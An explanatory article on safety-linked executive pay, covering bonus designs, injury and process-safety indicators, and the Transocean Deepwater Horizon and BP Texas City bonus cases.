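# Tying executive pay to safety performance

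## How executive pay works and how safety enters it

Safety-linked executive pay makes part of a senior manager's pay depend on how safely the company operated. Companies in oil, mining, electric power and aviation commonly use it, and some people now propose it for the heads of companies that build the most capable AI models. Usually the board of directors picks a measure, most often the worker injury rate, sets a target for the year and pays a larger or smaller bonus depending on the result. How much good this can do depends on how much money is tied to the safety result, usually a small amount, and on how closely the measure relates to the accidents the company most needs to prevent.

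### The parts of an executive's pay

A chief executive's pay at a large listed company has three main parts. The salary is fixed. The annual bonus, usually paid in cash, depends on results against targets the board sets. The long-term award, often by far the largest part, consists of shares or options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) that the executive receives after several years.

Benedict and Sayo (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season*, put median total pay for chief executives in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, at $17.5 million for 2025. For 2024, Tonello, Hodgson and colleagues, in *CEO and Executive Compensation Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*, found a median total of $16.5 million and a median payout of $2.5 million from bonus plans with preset targets. Dividing the 2024 medians gives a rough estimate of the annual bonus's share of pay, about 15%. The totals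 value shares on the day the company grants them, so an executive may eventually receive far more or far less.

Companies already tie much of executive pay to financial results. Tonello and colleagues report that about 90% of companies use a profit measure in the annual bonus, and that profit typically carries just over half of the weight. For long-term awards, nearly three-quarters of S&P 500 companies use total shareholder return, which is the rise in the share price plus dividends. If companies tie pay to safety at all, they usually do so through the annual bonus.

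A few directors on the board's pay committee (in the United States, the compensation committee) choose the measures, set the targets before the year starts and approve the payout after it ends. They rely on figures, including safety figures, from the company that the executive runs. Shareholders of US companies then vote on executive pay each year, but the vote does not bind the board, and only 31 companies lost one in 2025. Directors who specialise in safety may have no part in the process. *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), the US Chemical Safety Board's report on the 2010 blowout that killed 11 people in the Gulf of Mexico, gives an example. The pay committee at Transocean, the contractor that ran the rig, set the safety targets for bonuses, although the board had a separate committee for health, safety and environment.

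### Four ways to put safety into a bonus

The simplest method is a weighted measure. The board ties a fixed share of the bonus, called the weight, to safety and pays that share according to the safety result. Some boards combine several measures, including some that they assess by judgment rather than by numbers, into a scorecard with a single weight.

With a multiplier, which pay consultants call a modifier, the board first calculates the bonus from profit and other financial results, then scales the whole bonus up or down, within a set range, according to safety. Under a condition, the company pays no bonus unless it meets some minimum, for instance that no worker died. Transocean's 2009 plan had a milder version, in which a death could override the safety measure but did not affect the financial part of the bonus. Under board discretion, the pay committee can raise or lower the formula's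 result after the year ends, when the directors know what happened.

Suppose a chief executive earns $10 million in a year: $1.5 million in salary, a $1.5 million bonus if the company hits its targets, and $7 million in long-term shares. If safety has a 20% weight in the bonus, the safety result determines $300,000, or 3% of total pay. The percentage is the same for a package of any size with these proportions, since the bonus is 15% of total pay and 20% of 15% is 3%.

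| How safety enters | Rule in the invented package | Most that a bad safety year can cost | Share of total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted measure | 20% of the bonus depends on the injury rate | $300,000 | 3% |
| Multiplier | The whole bonus moves up or down by as much as 20% | $300,000 | 3% |
| Condition | No bonus if a worker dies | $1,500,000 | 15% |
| Board discretion | The committee may cut the bonus to any level | $1,500,000 in principle | up to 15% |

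None of the four affects the $7 million in shares unless the board also writes safety into the long-term award. A 4.3% rise in the share price adds about $300,000 to the value of those shares, as much as the whole safety portion of the bonus. An executive who could raise the share price by 5% by putting off maintenance would therefore come out ahead even after losing the whole safety bonus, as long as no serious accident happened in the meantime.

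The weight and the multiplier cost the executive the same amount in the table only because the bonus is exactly at its target. If a very profitable year doubled the bonus to $3 million, a 20% cut for poor safety would cost $600,000. If a bad year wiped out the bonus, the multiplier would have no effect, and safety would not affect the executive's pay just when the pressure to cut costs was greatest.

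A condition puts far more money at risk, but for a rare disaster the expected loss is still tiny. If the condition is that no major explosion occurs, and the chance of one is 1 in 100 each year, it costs the executive an average of $15,000 a year. A maintenance programme that halved the risk would raise the executive's expected bonus by $7,500 a year, which is unlikely to change the mind of someone earning $10 million. If the condition works, it must be through the attention and embarrassment that come with it.

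The Rock Center, a corporate governance centre at Stanford University, judges that a discrete weight on one measure generally creates the strongest incentive and discretion the weakest. This is plausible because an executive can work out in January what a lower injury rate will pay, but cannot predict what a committee will decide the following spring. Discretion is still useful because it lets a committee respond to an accident that none of the formula's preset measures covered.

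### What an injury rate counts

The usual safety measure in these plans is the total recordable incident rate, or TRIR:

TRIR = (recordable injuries × 200,000) ÷ hours worked

An injury is recordable if it leads to death, days away from work, restricted work or a transfer to another job, loss of consciousness, or medical treatment beyond first aid. The injury rate is the number of recordable cases multiplied by 200,000 and divided by the total hours worked. Because 100 people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks work 200,000 hours, the rate is the number of injuries per 100 full-time workers per year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How To Compute Your Firm's Incidence Rate for Safety Management* gives the example of a manufacturer whose 200 employees work 400,000 hours in a year and have 7 recordable cases. Its rate is 7 × 200,000 ÷ 400,000, or 3.5.

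One case more or less moves that rate by half a point. If a nurse closes one of the seven wounds with a plaster instead of stitches, the injury counts as first aid, it leaves the log, and the rate falls to 3.0. Severity makes no difference to the count: a cut that needs stitches adds one case, and so does a crushed hand. In the drilling industry's version of the formula a death also adds one. (The government's published rates leave deaths out and report them separately.)

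BLS's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026) gives a 2025 injury and illness rate of 2.3 for private industry in the United States. The rate was 1.7 in utilities and 1.1 in mining, quarrying and oil and gas extraction, compared with 1.8 in private-sector education. Decades of work on gloves, handrails and driving rules may partly explain the low rate in oil and mining. But drilling rigs are still more likely to explode than classrooms, so a board that wants to track explosion risk needs a different measure.

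### Personal safety and process safety

Safety engineers distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means protecting individual workers from common accidents such as falls. Process safety means preventing rare, large accidents such as explosions and blowouts, and it depends on design, engineering, operation and maintenance. A company can improve personal safety by getting people to wear the right equipment, but improving process safety may require it to replace a heat exchanger that has been in service for nearly 40 years.

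That example is real. In April 2010 a heat exchanger of about that age failed at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, and the explosion and fire killed seven workers. A few weeks earlier the refinery had won a national industry safety award, which was then based only on injury records. The CSB lists several such cases. A Phillips chemical plant had run for several million working hours without an injury that made a worker miss work before a series of explosions killed 23 people there in 1989. CITGO's refinery in Corpus Christi won the same award as Tesoro for its 2009 injury rate, although it had a major fire and a release of hydrofluoric acid that year.

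The CSB assembled the list from plants that had accidents, so the list doesn't show how often plants with bad injury records blow up. Without that comparison, it can't prove that the two kinds of safety are unrelated. It does show that a plant can have a very good injury rate and still be close to disaster, so the rate is a poor basis for rewarding anyone for preventing disasters.

Safety indicators can also be lagging or leading. A lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened, such as injuries or leaks. A leading indicator tracks precautions against future harm, for example by counting overdue inspections or unresolved audit findings. Either kind can concern personal or process safety. TRIR is a lagging indicator of personal safety, and the number of times supervisors watch workers for unsafe habits is a leading one. For process safety, a company might count gas releases (lagging)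 and overdue tests of shutdown valves (leading).

Leading indicators give companies something to reward during long periods without a major accident, but they are easy to satisfy on paper. On the Deepwater Horizon, the rig in the 2010 blowout, each worker had to hand in a card every day describing a safe or unsafe act. Crew members reported that the daily quota produced pointless observations, that safety meetings focused on the number of cards rather than their content, and that some people hesitated to write honest ones for fear of getting a colleague disciplined. This is gaming of a leading indicator, in which the measured number improves but the thing it is meant to measure does not.

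### The oil industry's four tiers

The best-developed attempt to measure process safety is API 754, a standard from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association. An explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 led to the standard. The Chemical Safety Board investigated and found that oil refiners and chemical companies typically tracked "slips, trips and falls" and had no effective indicators for catastrophic risk, according to its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022). The board recommended a common standard, and API published the first edition in 2010 and the fourth in August 2026.

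The standard sorts indicators into four tiers, from serious accidents down to routine precautions. The first two tiers count losses of primary containment, which are unplanned releases of material from the tank, pipe or vessel that should hold it. The examples for those two tiers come from API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022), which follows the third edition.

| Tier | What it counts | Examples |
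|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the greatest consequences | A death or an injury with days away from work; an officially declared evacuation; fire damage of $100,000 or more; 500 kg of flammable gas escaping outdoors within an hour |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A recordable injury; fire damage of $2,500 or more; 50 kg of flammable gas escaping outdoors within an hour |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Pressure passes a set limit and a relief valve or automatic shutdown operates |
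| 4 | The state of precautions and management | Inspections done on time; training up to date; proper review of changes to equipment |

The fourth edition adjusted both damage thresholds for inflation. Tiers 1 and 2 are mostly lagging indicators, and Tiers 3 and 4 are mostly leading ones. However, a Tier 2 leak can also serve as a warning if the company investigates it properly.

Pay committees face an awkward choice among the tiers. API (2026) regards Tiers 1 and 2 as suitable for public reporting and intends Tiers 3 and 4 for internal use, because those indicators are specific to each facility. A board can therefore compare its company's Tier 1 record with those of other companies, and shareholders can check it. But Tier 1 events are scarce. In 2025, 92 US refineries reported 77 Tier 1 events and 182 Tier 2 events to API, less than one Tier 1 event per refinery. API warns that year-to-year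 changes in such small counts are not usually a reliable sign of underlying performance, and it publishes a five-year average instead. An annual bonus, however, depends on a single year's results. Tier 3 and Tier 4 events are frequent enough to measure over one year, but outsiders have no benchmark for them and mostly never see the numbers, so they must trust the company's choice of what to count and how strictly.

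### The economic case for and against

The case for tying pay to safety is that directors cannot watch executives all day, but they can attach money to a result. The executive will then ask about that result, put it on agendas and set it as a target for the managers below. Even a small sum can signal that the board will not accept profit as an excuse for injuries, and on this view leaving safety out of the contract also sends a signal. The Macondo investigation offers some support for the idea that personal targets steer managers. A former BP vice-president of drilling described a performance contract with sharply higher production targets and heavy pressure to cut costs; he cut hundreds of millions of dollars in costs and raised production. His successor, who held the job at the time of the blowout, had cost goals in his contract but no matching goals for process safety.

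The case against is that people do what the measure rewards. Steven Kerr, a management scholar, made the point in 1975 in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, with examples such as universities that hope for good teaching and reward published research. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom turned it into a theory in 1991, usually known as the multitask model. An executive divides effort between two tasks, and the board can measure only the first. In the present case, let the first be preventing minor injuries and the second preventing explosions. The best bonus rate on the measured task, α, is then

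α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the company. The C terms describe how the personal cost of effort rises, and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of effort that leaves the second task for each unit added to the first. In the denominator, r is the executive's dislike of risk and σ² the random noise in the measure, so a noisier measure calls for a weaker bonus. The top line carries the main lesson. The board should subtract from the value of fewer minor injuries the value of the disaster prevention that the bonus drives out. If an hour on one task is simply an hour off the other, the ratio is 1 and the top line becomes B₁ − B₂. When preventing explosions is worth at least as much at the margin, the right bonus for reducing minor injuries is zero, or even negative. (Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will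 do some of the work without a bonus. If they would do none, paying nothing would achieve nothing.)

Defenders of injury bonuses can reasonably reply that the habits that prevent falls also make it easier to prevent explosions, because a crew that follows the rules on ladders also follows them on valves. If so, C₁₂ is negative, the subtraction in the formula becomes an addition, and the bonus should be larger than the value of fewer injuries alone would justify. The dispute therefore depends on a factual question about how managers spend their time. One discouraging example is the Deepwater Horizon, where visiting executives were touring the rig around the time of the blowout, partly to celebrate its excellent injury rate. The CSB found that they concentrated on personal safety. For such cases, Holmström and Milgrom suggest dividing the work, so that one person is responsible for the tasks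 that are easy to measure and another, whose pay depends little or not at all on measured results, is responsible for the rest.

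## Transocean's safety bonus for 2010, the year of the Deepwater Horizon explosion

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling the Macondo well for BP, exploded and killed 11 people. Nine of them worked for the rig's owner, Transocean, the world's largest offshore drilling contractor. A year later Transocean sent shareholders its proxy statement, the document that explains executive pay before the annual meeting. In it, the company called 2010 the "best year in safety performance in our company's history", as gCaptain reported in April 2011. This was more or less true by the measures in the company's bonus formula.

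### What the formula counted

In 2009, 20% of the executives' annual bonus depended on safety, split among three measures. The first was the total recordable incident rate (TRIR). The second was the total potential severity rate, which scored each incident by the harm it could have done. The third was the number of high-potential dropped objects, meaning objects that were heavy enough and fell far enough to kill someone or keep them off work for six months.

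| Measure | Share of the 2009 safety part | Share of the whole 2009 bonus | Share of the whole 2010 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIR | 35% | 7% | 12.5% |
| Total potential severity rate | 35% | 7% | 12.5% |
| High-potential dropped objects | 30% | 6% | not used |
| All safety | 100% | 20% | 25% |

The table also shows why accounts of the case give different figures for the weight. The CSB gives 20% because it describes the 2009 plan. For 2010, the board's pay committee raised the weight to 25% and removed the dropped-object measure, since the severity rate already covered falling objects.

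Transocean's *Form 10-K/A* (2011), an amended annual report for 2010, explains the severity rate. After an incident, the rig's managers filled in a report, and a calculator converted it into a score: 1 for an incident that could have required first aid, 3 for medical treatment, 5 for restricted work, 7 or 15 for time off work, and 30 for a death. The company converted the total score into a rate per 200,000 hours, as with TRIR. This improves on TRIR in one respect, because a heavy tool that falls and hits nobody still counts. But the scale stops at 30, so a near miss that could have destroyed the rig could score no higher than one that could have killed one person.

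None of the measures in the bonus formula covered process safety, such as whether crews kept wells under control or maintained the equipment meant to stop a blowout. Transocean did track "loss of containment", which is more closely related to process safety. A company table that the CSB reproduces shows 18 major reports of it by October 2009, against a limit of 25 for the year. The company classified these reports as environmental and left them out of the bonus.

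### The 2010 result, step by step

The committee set targets of 0.73 for TRIR and 38.0 for the severity rate. Hitting a target paid 100%, beating it by 10% paid 150%, and beating it by 20% paid 200%. Missing it by 10% paid 75%, missing it by 20% paid 50%, and missing it by more than 20% paid nothing. Results between these levels paid proportionately.

TRIR came in at 0.74, just short of the target, and earned 95.2%. (The rounded figures give 96.6%, so Transocean presumably calculated with more decimals.) The severity rate was 35.4, or 7% better than its target, and earned 134.8%. The two halves counted equally:

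(95.2% + 134.8%) ÷ 2 = 115%

Left alone, then, the formula would have paid executives more than their full safety bonus for the year of the explosion. Steven Newman, who had become chief executive that March, recommended setting the TRIR half to zero. The committee agreed, citing the deaths:

(0% + 134.8%) ÷ 2 = 67.4%

The decision took 47.6 points off a measure with a 25% weight, which cost each executive about 12% of their target bonus. Transocean (2011) reported in a May letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that Newman's safety bonus fell from $239,232 to $139,378. The cut totaled about $274,000 across the seven executives in the letter.

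It was odd to cancel the other half of the safety bonus and keep the payout for the severity rate. That rate was supposed to capture the worst accidents, and this was the worst the company had had. Cancelling the severity half instead would have cost the executives more, and cancelling both would have cost them 29% of target bonus.

Safety wasn't even the largest part of what they received. Cash flow, with half the weight, paid nothing, and neither did the measure for new rigs. A new business software system, with a 15% weight, contributed 28 points, against 17 from safety, for a total of 44.8% of target. (Transocean states the software payout as 173%, but its listed components come to 187%, and only the higher figure produces the total.)

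Newman's whole bonus was $374,062, about 6% of the $5.8 million in total pay reported in Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths*, an Associated Press story. His perquisites, including housing and vacation allowances, were worth more, at $622,057. The committee's safety cut was about $100,000, or 1.7% of his total pay, and his salary rose by twice that amount for 2011. In November 2010 the committee also gave three other executives shares with a target value of $2 million to keep them at the company, according to a draft report Transocean (2011) sent the SEC in August.

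Newman lost far more from the fall in Transocean's share price. The company granted options in February 2010 at $83.32 a share, and by the end of June the shares were at $46.33. His deferred shares were worth roughly $2 million at grant, and a fall of that size would take nearly $900,000 off that amount. The accident may not have caused all of the fall. Still, if any part of his pay gave him a strong financial reason to fear a blowout, it was his shares rather than his safety bonus.

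### Why nine deaths barely moved the rates

Transocean's employees worked 40.4 million hours in 2010, so nine deaths added only 0.045 to the company's total recordable incident rate (TRIR). Its TRIR of 0.74 implies about 149 recordable cases across the fleet, and each death counted the same as any of the other 140 cases.

The severity rate gave deaths more weight, but it too averaged them over the whole fleet. Incidents on the Deepwater Horizon scored 383 points over 113,032 hours, a rate of 677.7, which was 19 times the fleet's rate of 35.35. Transocean calculated the fleet's rate by pooling the rig with about 130 others. Without the Deepwater Horizon, it would have been 33.5. The rig's whole record for the year, including the explosion, therefore raised the fleet's severity rate by less than two points and cost executives about 3% of target bonus through the severity half of the formula.

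Transocean's severity rate counted only incidents involving its own employees, so it left out two of the dead, who worked for other companies. The formula also excluded the 200 million gallons of oil that the AP says spilled into the Gulf.

| Year | TRIR | Severity rate | Employee deaths | What the committee did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.86 | 34.0 | 2 | Set the safety part to zero |
| 2009 | 0.77 | 41.5 | 4 | Set the whole bonus to zero |
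| 2010 | 0.74 | 35.4 | 9 | Set half of the safety part to zero |

The "best year" claim holds for TRIR, which was lower in 2010 than in any other year in the company's figures back to 2000. The claim is less certain for severity, since the published rates for 2007 and 2008 were lower than the 2010 rate. Transocean had made its scoring stricter in 2009, and it calculated that the new method would have raised the 2008 rate to about 43.5. It gave no recalculated rate for 2007, when the published rate was 32.8 and no employee died.

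From 2007 to 2010, Transocean's total recordable incident rate (TRIR) fell every year and deaths rose every year. Four years of small numbers can't establish a pattern, especially when one accident accounts for all the deaths in 2010. But a director who watched only TRIR would have seen steady improvement. Outsiders saw signs of improvement too. In testimony to Congress after the explosion, Transocean cited its record-low TRIR for 2009 and a safety award that year from the Minerals Management Service, the federal agency that regulated offshore rigs.

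### The bonuses withheld for 2009

The committee had been much harsher a year earlier. The formula would have given executives 30.7% of their target bonus for 2009, but the committee paid them nothing after four employees died in separate accidents. The company said at the time that withholding the money would give executives more incentive to prevent "future fatal accidents" (Barr, 2011, *Bonuses come first at Transocean*).

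SEC staff asked why the committee had cancelled so much bonus pay after two deaths and then four, but so little after 11. Transocean replied that the 2009 deaths had occurred close together in time and in four different operating regions. It said the 2010 cut was due to the deaths at Macondo, and pointed to better safety rates across the fleet. The committee may have reasoned that four separate deaths in four regions suggest a problem with everyday safety throughout the company, while one accident may come from one crew's mistakes. But a committee that reasons this way will penalize executives more for scattered accidents than for a disaster, even though senior executives can contribute most by preventing disasters, since they decide on equipment, maintenance and staffing.

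In 2009, Transocean's executives lost their entire annual bonus over safety, and the Deepwater Horizon exploded the next year. This is the closest the case comes to a test of a large penalty, and the result is discouraging. One case proves little, and the explosion came too soon for a new incentive to change much. Even so, a penalty for four unrelated deaths gave executives no particular reason to examine how their crews controlled wells.

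### Doubts about the indicators, and the daily cards

Newman had seen part of the problem in September 2009, when, as Transocean's president, he told senior managers by email that he was "not convinced at all" that the company had chosen the right leading indicators. He wrote that the ones they reported were only different ways of counting incidents and had nothing to do with preventing them. He suggested asking each rig's manager how many jobs had started without the crew first discussing the risks. He expected them all to answer zero, but he thought asking how they knew would be useful because they would have to go out on deck to find out.

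It was a good idea, but the 2010 bonus plan contained nothing like it. The CSB published the email but does not report whether it reached the pay committee. That winter, the committee changed the safety measures by reducing the ways of counting incidents from three to two.

One of the company's internal leading indicators was the number of observation cards that crews handed in, but the cards did not affect executive bonuses. Workers got 15 minutes per shift to write the daily card. Some crew members hesitated to write the cards, apparently because a card could get someone punished. In the CSB's interviews, one worker reported seeing people fired over a bad card, and another reported being called into the office and berated the day after a colleague wrote one about him. Lloyd's Register, an inspection company, reviewed the rig's safety culture in March 2010, five weeks before the explosion,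 and the CSB cites that review as evidence of the crew's complaints about the cards.

Even honest and complete cards could have left out the hazard that killed crew members. Workers wrote about what they could see, such as a colleague without safety glasses or one properly tied to a safety line, and no one on deck can see the condition of a barrier thousands of feet down a well.

### The apology, the donation and the regulator

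Transocean defended itself by saying it had reported its statistics correctly. Its proxy statement mentioned the "tragic loss of life" and claimed an exemplary record only in statistical terms. When the criticism began, Ihab Toma, an executive vice-president, said that some of the wording "may have been insensitive" and that nobody had meant to minimise the tragedy. William Reilly, co-chair of the presidential commission on the disaster, said, "I think Transocean just doesn't get it."

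The defence's arithmetic is correct, but Transocean used the statistics to justify bonuses, so it matters whether they measure the right thing.

Within days the executives gave in, and it was announced that senior managers would donate their safety bonuses to a fund for the families of the 11 dead. Offshore's *Transocean executives donate to Memorial Fund for Macondo* (2011) reported the decision and Newman's "most sincere apologies." Fortune's *Transocean's safety bonus buffoonery* (2011) put the donation at more than $250,000, around a quarter of the top five executives' bonuses. McMahon's *Transocean execs keep most of their bonuses* put Newman's share at about $93,500, a quarter of his bonus, which matches safety's weight in the plan. But because the financial measures had paid nothing, safety accounted for 37% of his bonus, or $139,378. If McMahon's figure is right, Newman kept about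 $46,000 of his safety bonus.

The SEC's staff questioned the company for months, and as late as November 2011 they noted that its proposed explanation of the bonuses still left out the deaths in earlier years and the Deepwater Horizon's own severity rate (SEC, 2011). The amended report that followed later that month includes a table of deaths. Its list of highlights for 2010 no longer includes the claim of a best year, only lower rates across the fleet. Its passage on the severity rate gives a range of zero to 677.7 for individual rigs but doesn't identify the rig with the highest figure. The report also describes the 2011 bonus plan, in which the committee kept the weight of the safety measure at 25%.

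## BP's safety bonuses from Texas City to today

BP, the oil company that hired the Deepwater Horizon from Transocean, had a major explosion at its refinery in Texas City, Texas, five years before the blowout. The explosion, on 23 March 2005, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. In 2004 the refinery had won praise for a low injury rate, although workers died in two accidents there that year. After the explosion, BP began to change how it paid refinery managers, but its 2009 goals for managers of its Gulf of Mexico drilling still left out process safety. After the 2010 blowout, BP based most employees' bonuses on safety alone for three months.

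### Refinery bonuses before the explosion

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) urged BP to appoint an outside panel, and BP chose James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to lead it. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), or Baker Panel, examined safety management at the company's five US refineries but did not investigate the cause of the explosion. The CSB later blamed the explosion on failings at every level of the company.

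BP set its managers' annual goals in performance contracts. The panel found that BP had never included process safety targets in these contracts or in bonus plans at its refineries. Through 2005, the only safety measures in each refinery's business plan were the rates of recordable injuries and of injuries that kept people off work. The plans also contained detailed financial targets. In the panel's view, BP, like other companies, had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of explosions.

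Many workers the panel interviewed thought that financial and production goals motivated their supervisors more than process safety did, or even personal safety. In the panel's survey, 83% of employees in process safety jobs at the Cherry Point refinery agreed that short-term financial goals did not compromise process safety, compared with 56% at Texas City and 54% at Toledo. The panel's criticism of the contracts applied to all five refineries, so the contracts can't explain the gap of nearly 30 points between Cherry Point and the other two, which probably had more to do with local management and history.

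The panel also examined whom BP had penalised for the explosion. Chief executive John Browne's 2005 bonus was 40% lower than his 2004 bonus, although BP had just had its best financial year ever. BP did not explain the cut, but the panel inferred that the board had penalised him at least partly for Texas City. Senior executives in refining and marketing received bonuses that averaged 13% less than those of their peers in BP's other two divisions. BP did not tell the panel what these executives would have received without the accident, and the panel could not conclude that the company had truly held them accountable. Among lower-ranking staff, BP dismissed three hourly workers and three junior supervisors, and put the plant manager on paid leave.

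A 40% cut is a serious penalty, but without an explanation it gives the next chief executive little idea of what to do differently, beyond preventing an explosion.

### The Baker Panel's advice on pay

The panel recommended that "a significant portion" of refinery managers' and supervisors' total pay depend on process safety, along with a significant portion of other refinery workers' variable pay. It did not suggest a percentage. It also wanted process safety to count heavily in promotions.

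Since major accidents are too rare to measure anyone's performance by, the panel proposed judging managers on whether they closed the gaps between their refinery's practices and the best industry standards by fixed dates, and whether they met targets for leading and lagging indicators of process safety. The panel gave BP six months to adopt a reasonable set of indicators, because it thought a long search for a perfect set would do more harm than good. It suggested starting with an index of fires, explosions, hazardous releases and the injuries they caused, adjusted so that BP could compare refineries of different sizes. BP was to replace this index with a common industry standard once the industry agreed on one. API's tiers now serve as that standard.

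The panel also found that BP's system probably led to underreporting of incidents and near misses, and bonuses for fewer releases could easily have made this worse. Only 47% of process safety employees at Texas City disagreed with the statement that workers didn't bother to report minor process incidents. The panel recommended letting workers report nearly all unsafe acts without fear of punishment. That would help, but managers whose bonuses shrink with each report would still have a reason to discourage reporting.

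An example from BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, shows how hard it is to find a safety indicator worth tying pay to. On two processing units, the refinery had fitted rupture disks beneath the valves that relieve excess pressure. In an emergency, the disk was supposed to burst and the valve to open. But if pressure leaked into the space between them, the disk might not burst when it should. In March 2006 the panel's consultants found raised pressure in seven of eight assemblies in operators' logs from the previous two years. The instructions on the log sheet were to request a repair whenever any pressure was recorded, but repairs seldom lasted, so operators had apparently stopped requesting them. After the consultants warned the refinery, it removed the disks within two days.

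An injury rate would not have shown this hazard. A bonus for doing inspections on time would not have helped either, since the operators had done the inspections and written down the results. BP would have needed to count abnormal readings that nobody had acted on.

### What BP asked of its Macondo managers in 2009

By the time the Baker Panel reported, BP had started to include better process safety measures in refinery contracts and bonus plans. The panel's remit did not cover offshore drilling. The CSB later reviewed the performance contracts of BP employees at several levels of the company who were connected with the Macondo well. These contracts resembled the refinery contracts that the panel had criticised.

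The safety goals in these contracts covered injury rates and compliance items such as finishing training and following company policy. The cost goals were more demanding. The contract of the vice-president of drilling had cost goals that helped cut the 2009 operating budget by about 10%, but it had no matching goals for process safety.

BP already collected some of the numbers it would have needed. Managers in the Gulf of Mexico received a regular report called the Maroon Book. For 2009, it listed 28 losses of containment and 11 releases of flammable gas. BP left several of the report's indicators out of the performance contracts. The report had lines for overdue inspections and completed assessments of major accident risk, but no figures for either. It also did not count well kicks, which are unplanned flows of oil, gas or water into a well that can become blowouts if the crew fails to control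 them. Several of the Transocean rigs working for BP had experienced kicks.

A manager who concentrated on cost, output and injuries was doing what BP had asked for in writing, but this does not prove that anyone at Macondo took a risk to earn a bonus. BP was probably not unusual. A multinational audit of North Sea drilling in 2012 and 2013 found that performance measures often focused on speed and efficiency, with little or no mention of well control, and that penalties for slow progress were common.

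### The safety-only quarter

Bob Dudley took over as BP's chief executive in October 2010. Within weeks he told staff by email that safety alone would decide their bonuses for the last three months of the year. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Reward behaviours, not outcomes*, the existing plan tied 15% of the bonus to safety and 70% to operational or financial targets. The old measures still applied to January through September, as Censky (2010), in *BP to base bonuses on safety*, reported. If the four quarters counted equally, safety's weight for the whole year was

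(3 × 15% + 100%) ÷ 4 = 36%

This was more than double the old weight, though a long way from a bonus that depended only on safety.

A spokesman told CBS News that the rule applied mainly to people in operational jobs, who made up most of BP's 80,000 employees. Their managers were to ignore how much a plant produced and how long it ran without stopping. Dudley's email listed the criteria as "safety, compliance, silent running and operational risk management", and behaviour that supported these goals. ("Silent running" presumably meant running a plant without incidents.) Dudley also promised in the email to judge each business by its progress in reducing operational risks, according to Rowell in *Safety Versus the Bottom Line*.

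The criteria the press quoted included no numbers, so managers must have relied heavily on judgment. Relying on judgment makes it harder to earn a bonus by hiding an injury or two, but it leaves employees guessing what will satisfy their boss. About ten weeks is also far too short a time to tell whether a refinery has become less likely to explode.

Dudley had political reasons to act quickly. Insurance Journal (2010) reported that some US lawmakers blamed the Gulf spill, the Texas City explosion and the 2006 Alaska oil spills on a culture that encouraged managers to put profits first. Dudley rejected the charge, but he told staff that safety now came "well ahead of all other priorities", according to Energy Voice.

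Praise came from an unlikely quarter. Rowell, who writes for Oil Change International, a group that campaigns against fossil fuels, called the move innovative. The specialists interviewed by Canadian HR Reporter were more doubtful, for different reasons:

- Lou Vujanich, a pay consultant, warned that workers who think a safety target is out of reach will stop paying attention to it. He preferred to offer safety money on top of the normal bonus, so that it feels like a reward rather than a penalty.
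- Sandro Perruzza, of an Ontario workplace safety organisation, wanted companies to reward safe behaviour that managers observe, not injury counts.
- Brooks Patterson, a safety manager for a group of construction companies, said that reporting declines when safety affects bonuses. At some of his clients, a vice-president whose own bonus depended on incident rates would fly to the site if an injury came close to costing someone a day's work.

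Patterson's objection is the most serious, because it applies to any scheme that pays people for fewer reports. Vujanich's alternative changes the presentation more than the incentive, because missing a $1,000 supplement costs a worker as much as losing $1,000 from a bonus. Perruzza's advice is close to what BP asked for in its email, at least on paper, but the Deepwater Horizon's daily cards show that observing behaviour can also become a routine.

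Dudley meant the arrangement to be temporary. He wrote that in the longer term BP had to meet its safety, operational and financial goals together, and that it was reviewing how to build them into pay (*BP To Link Bonuses To Safety Performance*). Fortune's *A visit with BP's new CEO* (2011) reports that he also set up a new safety division with broad powers and that the two top executives in exploration and production left. Because so much changed at once, nobody could isolate the effect of one quarter's bonuses.

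The board decided the directors' 2010 bonuses separately. Dudley got no bonus, as City AM's *BP cancels its bonuses after Gulf disaster* reported, and neither did his predecessor, Tony Hayward, or Andy Inglis, the former head of exploration and production. The finance chief, Byron Grote, received 30% of his bonus, or $207,000, and Iain Conn, who ran refining and marketing, received £104,000, in recognition of good results in parts of BP unconnected with the spill. The board put a third of each man's bonus into shares that he would receive after three years if BP met safety and environmental conditions, according to The Independent's *BP bonuses for two directors despite US oil disaster*. BP was tougher than Transocean, which paid its chief executive a bonus for the same year.

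### The scorecards since then

By 2014 safety counted for 30% of the executive directors' annual bonus, double its share in the old staff plan. The board divided that weight equally among losses of containment, Tier 1 process safety events and recordable injury frequency (BP's name for the total recordable incident rate, or TRIR). In 2025 process safety counted for 15%, and the injury rate was no longer in the formula. The table draws on BP's pay reports for 2014 (BP, 2015) and 2025. Meeting a target earns points equal to the measure's weight, and the best possible result earns twice as many.

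| Bonus year | Measure | Weight | Target | Result | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Losses of containment | 10% | 3–10% improvement | 246 | 8.0 |
| 2014 | Tier 1 events | 10% | 3–10% improvement | 28 | 0 |
| 2014 | Recordable injury frequency | 10% | 3–10% improvement | 0.307 | 6.1 |
| 2025 | Tier 1 events | 7.5% | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| 2025 | Tier 2 events | 7.5% | 30 | 22 | 15 |
| 2026 | Tier 1 and Tier 2 events combined | 15% | Not yet published | – | – |

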